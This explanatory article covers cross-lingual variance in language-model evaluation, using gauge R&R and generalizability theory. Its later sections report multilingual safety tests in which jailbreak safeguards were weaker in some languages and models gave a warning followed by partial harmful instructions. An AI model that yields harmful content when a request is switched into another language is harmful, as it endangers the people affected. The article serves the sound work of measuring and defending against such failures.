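# Cross-lingual variance in language model evaluation and equivalent prompt sets across languages

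## Repeatability, reproducibility and where language fits

A language model is a program that learns from a large body of text to produce more text. Most of what people know about how well one works comes from tests, which are sets of questions with a procedure for scoring the answers. If a tester asks a model the same hundred questions in English and then in Hindi, some of the answers will differ, and often the total score will too. Cross-lingual variance is this spread in results when the same content is given in different languages. It is most similar to wording variance, the spread that appears when a tester rephrases or restyles a prompt (the text given to the model) within a single language.

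There are three ways to interpret cross-lingual variance. It may be measurement error, like the disagreement between two inspectors who use the same gauge on the same bolt. It may be a real difference in behaviour, such as when a model refuses a dangerous request in English but fulfils it in Zulu. Or the testers may have introduced the difference through a clumsy translation or a scoring method that works better in some languages than in others. A tester who treats the variance as error will want to average over languages, which is a mistake if the difference is real.

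Much of the vocabulary for this problem comes from manufacturing, where engineers have to know how much of the variation in their readings comes from the things they measure and how much from the measurement process.

### The gauge study

Suppose a plant machines steel shafts and checks their diameters with a micrometer. The readings vary partly because the shafts vary, which is what the plant wants to know about, and partly because measuring is imperfect. A gauge repeatability and reproducibility study, or gauge R&R, separates these two sources of variation. Chrysler, Ford and General Motors publish the car industry's handbook for such studies, *Measurement Systems Analysis* (2010), through a trade body, the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG).

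In the usual design, the plant picks ten parts that cover the range it produces. Three appraisers, the people who use the gauge, each measure the full set of ten three times, for a total of ninety readings. They measure the parts in random order, without knowing which numbered part they are holding or what the others read.

Repeatability is how closely readings agree when one appraiser measures the same part again with the same gauge under the same conditions. Reproducibility is how closely the averages agree when the appraiser changes, and engineers call disagreement between those averages appraiser variation. They also use both words for the size of the disagreement, so a large reproducibility figure means poor agreement.

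The arithmetic runs on variances. A variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and the variances of independent sources add:

total variance = part variance + gauge variance

gauge variance = repeatability variance + reproducibility variance

Each term on the right-hand side is a variance component, the part of the total spread that the analyst attributes to one source. Repeatability is the easiest to estimate, because it is the only reason one person's repeated readings of one part can differ. The appraisers' averages differ partly because the appraisers differ and partly because some repeatability noise remains in each average. In AIAG's worked example, each appraiser's average is based on thirty readings, so the analyst estimates the appraiser component by subtracting one-thirtieth of the repeatability variance from the variance of the three averages. The components are 0.040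 for repeatability and 0.051 for appraisers, which add up to 0.091 for the gauge, compared with 1.086 for the parts.

The estimate of the appraiser component is poor. As a standard deviation (the square root of the variance), it is 0.227, with a 90% interval from 0.129 to 1.001. The repeatability estimate of 0.200 has a much narrower interval, from 0.177 to 0.231. Ninety readings are enough to estimate fairly well how much one person's readings scatter, but three people are too few to show how much people in general differ. A test in three languages likewise gives a poor estimate of how much results vary across languages in general.

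### What the 10% and 30% limits measure

AIAG's rule of thumb is that a gauge is generally acceptable if it accounts for under 10% of the variation and not if it accounts for over 30%. Between those limits, the decision depends on the application and the cost of the gauge and any repairs.

The percentages are ratios of standard deviations. In the worked example, the gauge's standard deviation is 0.302 and the total is 1.085, so the gauge accounts for 27.9%, close to the upper limit of 30%. The same gauge accounts for 7.8% of the variance, and comparing that figure with the 10% limit would wrongly pass it. *Is my measurement system acceptable?*, a help page from the statistics software company Minitab, gives the equivalent limits for variance as 1% and 9%, the squares of 10% and 30%. Jiang and Yang (2026) point out in *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing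 Decision Lifecycle* that a threshold set under one measure of gauge quality does not carry over to another without further assumptions.

AIAG also warns against using the limits alone. A room thermostat can be good enough at 30% when a laboratory's would not be. A supplier who has to meet a limit may also do so by leaving real sources of variation out of the study, or by choosing parts that vary more than production does. A model tester can likewise drop a language whose scores are unstable, or add an old, weak model to the comparison, which widens the spread between models and shrinks the gauge's share of the total variation without improving the test.

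### From parts and appraisers to models and prompts

To carry these terms over to model evaluation, one has to decide what is measuring what.

| Gauge study | Model evaluation |
|---|---|
| Part | The model under test |
| Gauge | The test questions and the scoring procedure |
| Trial | Another run of the identical prompt |
| Appraiser | The wording or the language of the prompt |

Repeated runs matter because a model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Here, repeatability is agreement between runs of one prompt, and reproducibility is agreement when the wording or the language changes.

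The quality literature allows a language to fill the role that the manual gives to a person. AIAG notes that the operator is not a major source of variation in automated systems, so it describes reproducibility as variation between systems or between conditions of measurement. The conditions it lists include instruments, methods and environments. SAS's software documentation page *Measurement Systems Analysis* replaces the operator with a "condition", defined as "any condition that could affect the measurements".

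Emergency physicians have already used prompts as appraisers. In *Accuracy of a Commercial Large Language Model (ChatGPT) to Perform Disaster Triage*, Franc, Hertelendy and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 assign triage colours to 391 simulated disaster patients, running each of nine prompts ten times per patient. They treated the patients as the parts, the prompts as the appraisers and ChatGPT as the gauge, since they wanted to know whether it could sort patients. When the aim is to measure how good the model itself is, the model becomes the part and the test becomes the gauge. Franc, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Repeatability, reproducibility, and diagnostic accuracy of a commercial large language model (ChatGPT)*, likewise separated the effect of repeated runs from that of changed prompts for emergency-department patients.

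The disaster study shows how easily the two scales can be confused. Franc and colleagues attribute 14% of the variation to repeated runs, about 4% to prompts and 81% to patients. Only shares of variance should add up to roughly 100%, as these do, yet the study cites the 10% and 30% limits, which apply to standard deviation. If these are variance shares, the combined 18% for runs and prompts is about 43% of the standard deviation, well above the upper limit. The choice of prompt also had a large effect on accuracy, which was 46.7% with the worst prompt and about 72% with the best. The prompts' share of the variation is small partly because the patients differed so much from one another.

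Treating language as an appraiser is an imperfect analogy. A shaft has the same diameter whoever measures it, but a model may not have a single level of knowledge or caution that the English and Hindi tests both approximate. The prompt is also an input that the model responds to, whereas an inspector's grip should not affect the shaft. The arithmetic works whether or not a single underlying level exists, but calling differences between languages "error" assumes that it does.

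### A study of answers about bird flu

*Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash on H5N1* (Dalla Pria, Nelson and Ivanek, November 2026) uses the two terms to measure something different. The researchers took 15 questions about the H5N1 bird flu virus from public Reddit discussions and asked each model every question 30 times. They also reworded each question in five reasoning styles, such as "think step by step" or starting from a prior belief and updating it, and ran each version 30 times on both models, for a total of 5,400 answers.

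The researchers compared answers by turning each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measuring how closely the embeddings' directions matched. They rescaled the result so that 1 means the same direction and 0.5 means unrelated content. Repeatability, the average similarity between answers to the identical question, was 0.932 for GPT-5 and 0.968 for Gemini 3 Flash. Reproducibility, the similarity across the five styles, was 0.962 for GPT-5 and 0.966 for Gemini 3 Flash.

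GPT-5 thus appears more consistent when the question changes than when it stays the same. The method of calculation probably explains much of this odd result. For repeatability, the researchers compared single answers. For reproducibility, they averaged the 30 answers in each style and then compared the five averages. Averaging removes most of the run-to-run noise, and Dalla Pria and colleagues acknowledge that this can push reproducibility scores up. A gauge study avoids the mismatch by putting both quantities on one scale, where the analyst can subtract the leftover noise, as in the one-thirtieth correction above. The H5N1 scores are similarities, so analysts cannot add them into a total or compare them with the 10% and 30% limits. The study also did not vary the language. It does show that, on these questions, both models gave answers with much the same meaning from run to run and from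 style to style, though the researchers note that this does not establish whether the answers were correct.

### Facets, interactions, and random or fixed languages

A factory study usually has one kind of appraiser, but in a multilingual test several things vary at once: language, wording, test item, and perhaps the judge that scores the answers. Generalizability theory, a branch of educational measurement, calls each of these conditions a facet and estimates a variance component for each. Researchers have only recently applied it to language models. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial for researchers who use models to rate language learners, treats prompts, models and runs as facets. *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses* (2026) treats query language as a facet, along with the provider's system, the prompt task and the brand under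 discussion. It also cautions that the language component describes the scored responses, so it includes any differences in how the automatic scorer treats each language. This caution applies to any such study.

Facets can also interact. Minitab describes an interaction as an operator measuring different parts differently. In model testing, it means that a change of language helps or hurts some models more than others. For example, if one model scores 82 in English and 70 in Hindi, and another scores 76 in English and 74 in Hindi, the average drop of 7 points is the effect of language. The interaction is the difference between the two models' drops, 12 points and 2 points, which in this case reverses their ranking. JMP's *About the Gauge R&R Method* (2026) counts the operator-by-part interaction as part of reproducibility, along with the operator's own component. The interaction happened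 to be zero in AIAG's example, but it would be optimistic to assume the same for languages.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, lists seven variance components for a design with models, items and raters: one for each facet, one for each pair of facets, and one for all three together. Adding language as a fourth facet raises the total to fifteen. To separate the effect of language from that of wording, the tester also needs each rewording in every language. This requires a semantically equivalent prompt set, in which prompts are matched item by item across languages and meant to make the same request.

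Many tests mark each answer right or wrong, and AIAG excludes such pass/fail results from the methods described here. One solution is to average over many questions, so that each reading is a percentage. Stanford AIMS Lab instead models the log-odds of a correct answer, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of being right to the chance of being wrong. The components again add on this scale.

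The analyst first has to decide whether each facet is random or fixed. The conditions in a random facet are a sample from a larger set, and others from that set might have served as well. Wording is a natural example, because the five phrasings in the test stand in for the thousands that users might type. A fixed facet contains the only conditions of interest. Language is fixed for a clinic that serves patients in English, Spanish and Tagalog, because the clinic needs results for those three languages rather than for languages in general.

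Even in factories, operators are not always a random sample. JMP tells users to select operators at random, while AIAG recommends choosing from those who normally operate the instrument. If a plant has only three such people, a study of all three covers the whole population. Languages are even harder to treat as random because testers tend to pick them for their number of speakers or the ease of finding translators, so a variance component estimated from English, French, German and Spanish is weak evidence about Yoruba.

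### A worked example

The figures below are invented. Suppose a tester scores many models from 0 to 100, with repeated runs in several languages and wordings, and finds that single scores have a variance of 100 (a standard deviation of 10 points). Suppose also, to keep the arithmetic short, that every interaction except the one between model and language is zero.

| Source of spread | Role in the gauge study | Variance (and % of total variance) | Standard deviation | % of total standard deviation |
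|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Part | 64 | 8.0 | 80% |
| Language | Reproducibility | 9 | 3.0 | 30% |
| Wording | Reproducibility | 4 | 2.0 | 20% |
| Model-by-language interaction | Reproducibility | 7 | 2.6 | 26% |
| Repeats | Repeatability | 16 | 4.0 | 40% |
| **Whole gauge** | Reproducibility + repeatability | **36** | **6.0** | **60%** |
| **Total** | | **100** | **10.0** | **100%** |

The gauge accounts for 36% of the total variance, and its standard deviation is 60% of the total standard deviation. Variances add, so 64 and 36 make 100. Standard deviations combine through their squares, so 8 and 6 make 10 because 8² + 6² = 10², and their percentages, 80% and 60%, add up to 140%. Minitab's *More on How to Interpret Gage R&R Output* explains how each scale is useful. Shares of variance add up to 100%, so they show how much of the spread comes from each source. Standard deviations are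 in the units of the data, so they show that a typical error is 6 points when scores typically vary by 10.

By the car industry's rule this is a bad test, because its 60% is twice the limit of 30% (in variance terms, 36% against a limit of 9%). AIAG also calculates how many distinct categories a gauge can distinguish, and asks for at least five. The formula is 1.41 times the part standard deviation divided by the gauge standard deviation, rounded down, which here reduces 1.88 to one. Minitab describes a more lenient scheme by the statistician Donald Wheeler, which grades gauges on whether they can detect a shift in a process. Under that scheme, a part share of 64% falls in the second of four grades. All these ratings apply to a single run in one language and one wording, and averaging over more runs, languages or wordings reduces the error.

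How much of the 36 counts as error also depends on what the tester wants to know. If the tester only wants to rank the models and gives them all the same prompts in the same language, the language component of 9 and the wording component of 4 shift every score equally and cannot change the ranking. Only the interaction and repeat components, which total 23, can change it.

If the buyer will deploy the model only in Hindi, language is fixed and its variance component of 9 drops out. The interaction remains, but it now counts as a real difference between models, because being unusually good in Hindi is part of what makes one model better than another. The variance from real differences therefore rises from 64 to 71, and the error variance falls to 20, all of it from wording and repeats. The gauge accounts for 22% of the variance, or 47% of the standard deviation. That is still too much by AIAG's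 guidelines, but the buyer can reduce it with more wordings and more runs in Hindi, and would learn nothing more from a test in French.

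## The case for counting language as measurement error

Most published claims about a model, unlike the Hindi buyer's question, are not limited to one language. When a developer announces that a model scores 82 on a reasoning test or refuses 97% of dangerous requests, readers take the figure as a fact about the model, even if every question was in English. The case for treating language as a source of measurement error is that the choice of English affected the figure, much as the choice of inspector affects a reading, and more testing in English cannot show by how much.

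### What more English testing leaves in place

Suppose the claim concerns a model's average score over all the languages that people might use with it. Any one score is then a sum of effects:

score = general average + model + language + model-by-language + wording + repeat

The claim is about the first two terms. The other four are error, because another language, wording or run would have given different values. A test averages many scores, and averaging n independent draws of an effect divides its variance by n. The size of the error therefore depends on how many separate draws of each effect the test contains. A test with L languages, W wordings in each language and R repeats of each wording has only L draws of the language effect and of the model-by-language interaction. It has LW draws of the wording effect and LWR draws of the run-to-run noise. Hence:

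error variance = (language + model-by-language)/L + wording/(LW) + repeats/(LWR)

The invented table in the previous section had variances of 9 for language, 7 for the model-by-language interaction, 4 for wording and 16 for repeats. A tester who can afford 100 calls to a model, each producing one score, might make them all in English, with 20 wordings and 5 repeats of each:

(9 + 7)/1 + 4/20 + 16/100 = 16.36

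The same 100 calls could instead cover four languages, with 5 wordings in each and 5 repeats:

(9 + 7)/4 + 4/20 + 16/100 = 4.36

| Design | Calls | Error variance of overall score | Standard deviation | Error variance for ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 language, 20 wordings, 5 repeats | 100 | 16.36 | 4.0 | 7.16 |
| 1 language, 200 wordings, 50 repeats | 10,000 | 16.02 | 4.0 | 7.00 |
| 4 languages, 5 wordings, 5 repeats | 100 | 4.36 | 2.1 | 1.91 |
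| 20 languages, 5 wordings, 1 repeat | 100 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 0.51 |

A hundred times as many English calls barely reduce the error, because the language terms still rest on a single draw.

The last column is for ranking models on identical prompts, where the language and wording components cancel, as in the earlier example. What remains is 7/L + 16/(LWR), or 7.16 in English and 1.91 over four languages. (The table assumes that no wording favours one model over another.)

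The English-only tester cannot detect any of this. Every English score contains the same language effect, so that effect adds no variance. The interaction is also constant for each model, so a model that happens to be unusually good in English looks like a better model overall. Across many models, the variance of the average scores would be 71.16, with 64 from quality, 7 from the interaction and 0.16 from noise. The tester would mistake the interaction for quality and conclude that 71/71.16, or 99.8%, of the variance between models is real. For a ranking meant to hold across languages, the correct share is 64/71.16, or 90%.

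The formula assumes that the tester writes new wordings for each language. If the tester instead translates the same five wordings into all four languages, and a wording that helps in one language helps in the others, the test has 5 draws of the wording effect instead of 20, and the error variance rises from 4.36 to 4.96. The formula also assumes that the languages are a random sample from a large population of languages. If the claim covers only the four languages tested, both language terms are zero.

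Real variances can be larger than those in the invented table. *DEPART* (Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues, 2026) analysed the scores of seven models in 63 languages. The standard deviation between languages was about 8 points on tests of understanding and 9 on tests of reasoning, compared with 3 in the table. Even after the researchers adjusted for measurable features of the languages and models, the model-by-language interaction had a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points, compared with 2.6 in the table.

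### Generalizability theory and the decision study

This reasoning comes from generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and two colleagues introduced in 1963. They worked on tests of people, where the examiner, the questions and the occasion can all vary. Stanford AIMS Lab explains that the conditions of a test are a sample from a universe of conditions the tester might equally have used, and that a score is dependable only as far as it generalizes from that sample to the universe. The tester therefore has to define the universe before calculating any error. "English questions of this kind" and "questions of this kind in any language" are different universes, and the same data support generalizing to them to different degrees.

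The tester first runs a generalizability study, a pilot that varies the facets together, and estimates a variance component for each. The pilot needs repeated runs because, with only one answer per combination, the tester cannot tell whether a model is weak on a particular question in Hindi or answered wrongly by chance. In a decision study, the tester then puts those components into a formula that predicts the error of other designs before running them. The table above is a small decision study on invented components.

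The theory separates error that affects rankings from error that affects levels. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) defines both for a study in which models rate patients. Relative error variance includes only the interactions that involve the patient, each divided by the number of conditions averaged over. Absolute error variance adds the effects that do not involve the patient, such as one model's general severity. Each has a coefficient, equal to the variance of interest divided by the sum of that variance and the error variance. When the models themselves are being measured, the invented figures give coefficients of 0.90 for ranking and 0.80 for levels with 100 English calls. Using four languages raises these to 0.97 and 0.94. If the tester needs 0.90 for levels, three languages are enough, since the coefficient is 0.88 with two and 0.92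 with three when the totals are held at 20 wordings and 100 calls.

A decision study can also project low reliability even for a larger evaluation. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) applied one to the measured safety of five models, using four benchmarks and four scaffolds (the programs that organise how a model works through a task). It reports a ranking coefficient of 0.25 for that design and projects only 0.51 for twelve benchmarks and eight scaffolds. The estimate is very uncertain with so few models (its 95% interval runs from 0.00 to 0.88). The main obstacle was that the models' ranking changed from one benchmark to the next, an interaction that accounted for about 59% of the variance.

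A simpler ratio measures how far a result depends on the instrument. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) divides the variance specific to a pairing of model and instrument by the sum of that variance and the variance that is stable across instruments. A value near one means the measurement describes the pairing rather than the model. For language, the ratio is the model-by-language component divided by the sum of that component and the model component. It is 7/71, or 10%, for the invented table. The variance shares that Uppadhyay and colleagues estimated give 9% for understanding but 43% for reasoning. These are rough figures from seven models, but they suggest a model's advantage on a reasoning test in one language may depend largely on that language.

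### Hidden error in English-language tests

In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) applied the theory to several kinds of English-language test. Messing treats a score as the sum of effects for the test item, the prompt wording, the language model and the temperature (a setting that controls how randomly the model picks its words), plus interactions between pairs of these and a residual. Items and wordings are random facets, while model and temperature are fixed.

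The method makes three assumptions. Repeats and prompt variants must be exchangeable, meaning there is no reason in advance to expect one to score higher than another. The effects must add up, with no important interactions among three or more facets. The random effects must be independent and normally distributed. Messing simulated data that broke these assumptions in several ways, and the projected errors were off by at most 9%.

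Results for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, show why a small variance component can matter. Across 200 questions, differences between questions accounted for 43.4% of the variance in single answers and prompt wording for only 0.5%. Averaging over 200 questions divides the question component by 200, leaving about 0.2%, but using one wording leaves the full 0.5%. Wording therefore adds more than twice as much error variance to the final score as the choice of questions. Similarly, an English-only benchmark uses one language, so adding questions does not reduce the error from language.

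Messing then compared ways of using the same budget on MMLU. Repeating each question three times wasted two-thirds of the calls. Asking as many questions as possible worked until all 200 had been used, after which a larger budget made no difference. Using the remainder for more wordings halved the error compared with standard single-prompt testing. The usual 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 91% to 93% of the time because they didn't account for wording. The intervals from the full decomposition contained it at least 98% of the time.

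Wording mattered much less in a test of safety judgments. Messing had three LLM judges (language models that score another model's answers) label 141 answers to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, as safe or unsafe. The test used five wordings of the instruction, three temperatures and eight repeats, for a total of 50,760 calls costing about $12. Disagreement between judges about particular answers made up 44% of the variance, and wording about 4%. Compared with one judge and one wording, a design with three judges, three wordings and no repeats cut the standard error, the typical error of the average, by 49% and cost nine times as much. The full set of repeats and wordings cost 120 times as much and cut the error by only a further 3%.

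The main source of error differed from task to task, and a tester who had guessed would have spent money on the wrong facet. These studies show that the method can find and reduce errors that ordinary reporting omits, as it would have to do for language. They leave open where language would rank among the sources of error, because all of Messing's tasks were in English and Messing lists multilingual settings as untested.

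### High agreement between runs

Repeated runs that give nearly the same scores can falsely reassure a tester. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* uses simulated data to show why. The simulation has 120 requests written by learners of English. Three models rate each request under four wordings of the scoring instructions, five times per wording, which makes 7,200 ratings. The requests are the objects of measurement, and the models are the raters.

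For a given model and wording, Krippendorff's alpha between the five runs was .91 to .94 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The coefficient for generalizing a single rating to other models and wordings was only .74. Most studies would measure only the agreement between runs and call the ratings reliable.

Both figures follow from the same variance components. Real differences between the learners' requests contributed 1.089, interactions of those requests with models and wordings contributed 0.278, and run-to-run noise contributed 0.108. A check between runs keeps the model and the wording constant, so their quirks recur every time and pass for real differences:

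(1.089 + 0.278)/1.475 = .93

If the ratings are supposed to hold for other models and wordings, the quirks count as error:

1.089/1.475 = .74

Running one configuration five times raises the coefficient only from .74 to .78, whereas four calls spread over two models and two wordings raise it to .88. These figures come from variance components chosen for the tutorial, so they don't indicate how large the components are in real data. But the same arithmetic applies to the English-only tester who believed that 99.8% of the variance was real.

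The simulation also contains a fault that no coefficient detects. All three models reward long answers more than the human raters do, and averaging over the models preserves this shared bias. Averaging over languages has the same weakness. If the original English question has a wrong answer key and every translation keeps it, the scores may agree closely across languages and still be wrong.

### When a translation counts as another measurement

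Treating variants as exchangeable makes sense only if they all measure the same thing, or construct. Messing used rewordings meant to be semantically equivalent. In the tutorial's terms, a paraphrase that adds a scoring criterion is "a different instrument, not a different prompt". Translations must meet the same condition, which is harder for them. A Hindi version of a question may use a rarer word than the English one, or refer to a law that few Hindi speakers would know. The formula would count the resulting gap in scores as language variance, although the model had faced a harder question. Adding languages would then shrink the calculated error without making the questions equivalent, so the tester has to check equivalence separately.

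Each language also needs the same set of questions. Hu, Vulić and Korhonen (2025), in *Quantifying Language Disparities in Multilingual Large Language Models*, adapted generalizability theory to published multilingual scores and found that simple averages ranked Haitian Creole among the ten best-served languages. It appeared in only one dataset, on which models do well, and it fell to 34th after they adjusted for the difficulty of each dataset. They treated language as a fixed effect. Partly because many benchmarks publish only averages over languages, they also left out the model-by-language interaction, which matters for ranking models.

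The assumption that languages are exchangeable is hard to defend even when the translations are perfect. Most models can be expected to do better in English than in Yoruba because they learn from far more English text. An English-only score will therefore usually be too high as an estimate for all languages, and the variance formula does not include this bias. Messing's simulations covered prompts whose effects varied by different amounts, but that is a milder problem than an error whose direction is known in advance. A tester can partly correct for the bias by grouping languages according to how much training text exists in them, since languages within a group are closer to interchangeable. The tester then draws at random within each group and weights each group by its share of the languages the claim covers.

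### Whom the average describes

The main objection to this view is that an average over languages may not describe how the model performs for any actual user. If a model scores 82 in English and 70 in Hindi, the average is 76, but people who write only in Hindi get the performance that scored 70. Hu and colleagues also note that ranking models by one number raises a fairness problem when no model is best in every language. The comparison with inspectors is weakest here, because it doesn't matter to a plant which inspector measured the shaft, while a Hindi speaker cares how the model performs in Hindi, especially if the gap is systematic.

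Proponents reply that the average is the right quantity for a claim about all the languages, and that people often make such claims. *New Report*, a 2026 summary of statistical guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), draws a similar distinction for test questions. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the questions in a benchmark, and generalized accuracy is performance on the wider set of similar questions. NIST finds that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because estimates of generalized accuracy are more uncertain.

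With the invented figures, 100 English calls measure performance in English with an error variance of 0.36, or a standard deviation of 0.6 points. The same calls estimate performance across languages with a standard deviation of 4.0 points. A developer who finds the cross-language average meaningless can limit the claim to English and report the 0.6, but that figure would be wrong for a claim about the model in general.

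Anyone who wants an average still has to choose its weights. Equal weights make Icelandic count as much as Hindi. Weighting by users gives the expected score for a randomly chosen user. In the example above, that would be 80.8 if nine in ten users wrote in English and the rest in Hindi. A regulator might care more about the people the model serves worst and want the lowest score instead, which an English-only test also cannot supply.

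## The case for measuring each language separately

A regulator who asks for a model's lowest score across languages is no longer treating the languages as interchangeable tests. Supporters of separate measurement would go further and report a score for each language. They reject averaging because an average doesn't tell a Hindi speaker how the model behaves in Hindi. If a model gives more harmful answers in Telugu than in English, they want the tester to report that difference as a finding about the model.

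One reason to expect such differences is that developers rarely train models to refuse dangerous requests in languages other than English, according to *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. When they do, they cover only a handful of languages with plentiful text. Caution learned mostly from English examples may carry over unevenly to other languages.

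Language is then a fixed facet, as it was for the Hindi buyer, and each language gets its own score and margin of error. The case for separate scores depends on evidence that the model's answers themselves differ between languages, because a Telugu speaker would learn nothing about the model from a gap created by a translator or scorer.

### The joint testing exercise

Government institutes looked for that evidence through their International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK AI Security Institute (2026) gives the network's earlier name as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Singapore led the work, with Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) give the full account in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*.

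The institutes tested two open-weight models (models that anyone can download), Mistral Large and Gemma 2, and published the results under the labels Model A and Model B. They used ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. The full English set had 699 prompts in five harm categories: privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking (attempts to get around a model's safeguards). Most came from two benchmarks, AILuminate and Meta's CyberSecEval, and 48 came from a Japanese dataset on private and sensitive information. The institutes produced over 6,000 translations, partly by machine, and had native speakers check them.

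An LLM judge and human annotators then marked each answer as acceptable or not. An acceptable answer had to be both relevant and safe. When the judge and the human disagreed, the human label counted.

Mean acceptability was 85.1% for Model A and 73.7% for Model B. Other languages, including well-resourced ones such as Japanese and Mandarin Chinese, tended to score slightly below English, but all stayed within about 10% to 15% of the English results. The gap varied by type of harm. Safeguards against intellectual property violations were the strongest in most languages. Safeguards against jailbreaking were the weakest, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time. The difference between the two models also varied by language, and was up to 31 percentage points in Kiswahili.

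On privacy, English did worse than other languages. Its acceptability rate was about 8% below the best other language for Model A and about 14% below for Model B. With 148 privacy prompts, the difference between two languages has a standard error of roughly 5 points if the answers are independent, and the best of several languages will score high partly by luck. Chance could explain Model A's gap but is less likely to explain Model B's. If the reversal is real, no single correction for non-English languages would fit all five categories.

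### Different answers or different marking

When a model's English answer to a prompt is rated acceptable and its Korean answer is not, the answers may differ in content, or the annotators may have judged similar answers differently. Vij and colleagues found that over 80% of such mismatches came from differences in content rather than the annotators' subjectivity.

This is good evidence against inconsistent human marking as the explanation, but it leaves two others open. Translation may have slightly changed the meaning of the prompt, or the model's answer may simply have varied between runs. A second English run would also produce some mismatches with real differences in content. The published results come from a single run per language. The institutes judged the results consistent enough after preliminary checks with three English runs and two Japanese runs, but comparing mismatches between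 languages with mismatches between runs would have tested directly whether variation between runs explains the differences.

The Cantonese results show why that comparison matters. Canada's annotators found that answers were acceptable only in English about as often as they were acceptable only in Cantonese. Most of these mismatches also reflected real differences in content. Run-to-run randomness would produce this balance, but so would different weaknesses in each language that happened to cause failures about equally often. The Cantonese test was also small. Its 148 prompts covered privacy, sensitive information and intellectual property, but not jailbreaking, where other languages did worst.

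Some behaviours are easier to attribute to language. Models mixed other languages into their answers in every language except English and French. In Cantonese, Kiswahili, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu, they sometimes gave a warning and then provided partial harmful instructions. Refusals in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi tended to avoid a direct no, which would seem impolite. These indirect refusals may be just as safe as direct ones, so a tester who reports languages separately still has to decide which differences matter.

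The LLM judge was less reliable in some languages than in others. It disagreed with the human annotators on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin Chinese, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French, 6.7% in Korean, and 5% or less in the other four languages. The most common disagreement was that the judge accepted an answer in which a warning preceded harmful content, so disagreements in opposite directions may not have cancelled out in the total score. The disagreement rate in Japanese was larger than the gap between English and the other languages, so a test that relied on the judge alone could have badly mismeasured that gap.

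The human labels are also limited, because most languages had few annotators and little cross-checking, and some had only part of the prompt set. Both models date from 2024, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current systems.

### Agents in nine languages

The network next tested agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks. The UK AI Security Institute counts this as its third joint exercise. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 156 tasks about fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The institutes gave these tasks to two models in English and eight other languages, which now included Hindi but no longer included Cantonese or Malay.

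Agents passed far less often than the chat models had. Depending on the language, one model passed about 33% to 57% of tasks and the other about 14% to 35%. If each model had the same true pass rate in all nine languages, sampling error with 156 independent tasks per language would typically produce a gap between the best and worst languages of about 12 points for the first model and 10 for the second. The observed gaps are 24 and 21 points, about twice as wide.

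The ranking of the languages was not stable, however. English had a slightly higher pass rate overall, at about 40%, but only one of the two models did better in English, and Seah and colleagues found no consistent pattern across risks and scenarios. A tester could not have used one model's results to predict where the other would do badly.

Some of the excess spread probably came from the test. The institutes had to translate parts of the tools' code as well as the tasks, and a tool could fail if a name changed in the task but not in the tool. On some harmless tasks, a technical failure counted as a failed safety test. About 30% of harmless tasks failed in execution even in English, so the pass rate reflects both caution and competence. When the task was in Telugu, one model answered in Telugu only about half the time.

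LLM judges were less reliable when grading agents than when grading chat answers. One judge disagreed with humans on 15% to 36% of agent tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The judges were usually more lenient than the humans, but both were stricter in Mandarin Chinese, so applying the same adjustment to every language would not have corrected their scores.

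### Languages that are predictably hard

Averaging over languages treats them as random draws, which is doubtful because models learn from far more text in some languages than in others. Uppadhyay and colleagues quantified this problem for tests of accuracy. They estimated variance components and examined whether the same languages were hard for all seven of their models and whether any feature of a language predicted its score.

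For each of 15 benchmarks, they ranked the languages by each model's score and calculated Kendall's W, which is 1 if all the models produce the same order and 0 if the orders have nothing in common. W ranged from 0.31 to 0.91, with a median of 0.73. With seven models, a W of 0.73 means the average correlation between two models' rankings is about 0.68, so a language that is hard for one model is usually hard for the others.

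The hard languages are mostly those with little text on the web. Uppadhyay and colleagues sorted languages into five tiers by the resources available for them, and the average score rose at every step:

| Resource tier | Average score |
|---|---|
| 1 (fewest resources) | 42% |
| 2 | 47% |
| 3 | 53% |
| 4 | 60% |
| 5 (most resources) | 70% |

A tester who draws languages only from the top tier will get about 70%, while an equal mix of all five tiers gives about 55%. Adding more top-tier languages narrows the calculated margin of error around 70% without moving the estimate any closer to 55%. (These averages pool benchmarks of differing difficulty, so not all of the 15 points need come from language.)

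To see how much of the gap was predictable, the researchers added facts about each language to their statistical model: its resource tier, its script and family, and its distance from English in grammar, sound and geography. On tests of understanding, this cut the standard deviation between languages from 7.8 points to 3.5. In terms of variance, the share explained is

1 − 3.5²/7.8² ≈ 0.80

which is close to their full estimate of 79%, with a 90% interval from 57% to 93%. For reasoning, the standard deviation fell from 8.8 points to 2.1, and the explained share was 92%, with an interval from 73% to 99%.

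The best single predictor of a model's score in a language was how similar its internal activity was when it processed the same sentences in English and in that language. This similarity depends on both the model and the language. An increase of one standard deviation was associated with scores 6.5 points higher on understanding and 9.4 points higher on reasoning. This is a correlation, but it suggests that much of the gap lies in how the model processes the language.

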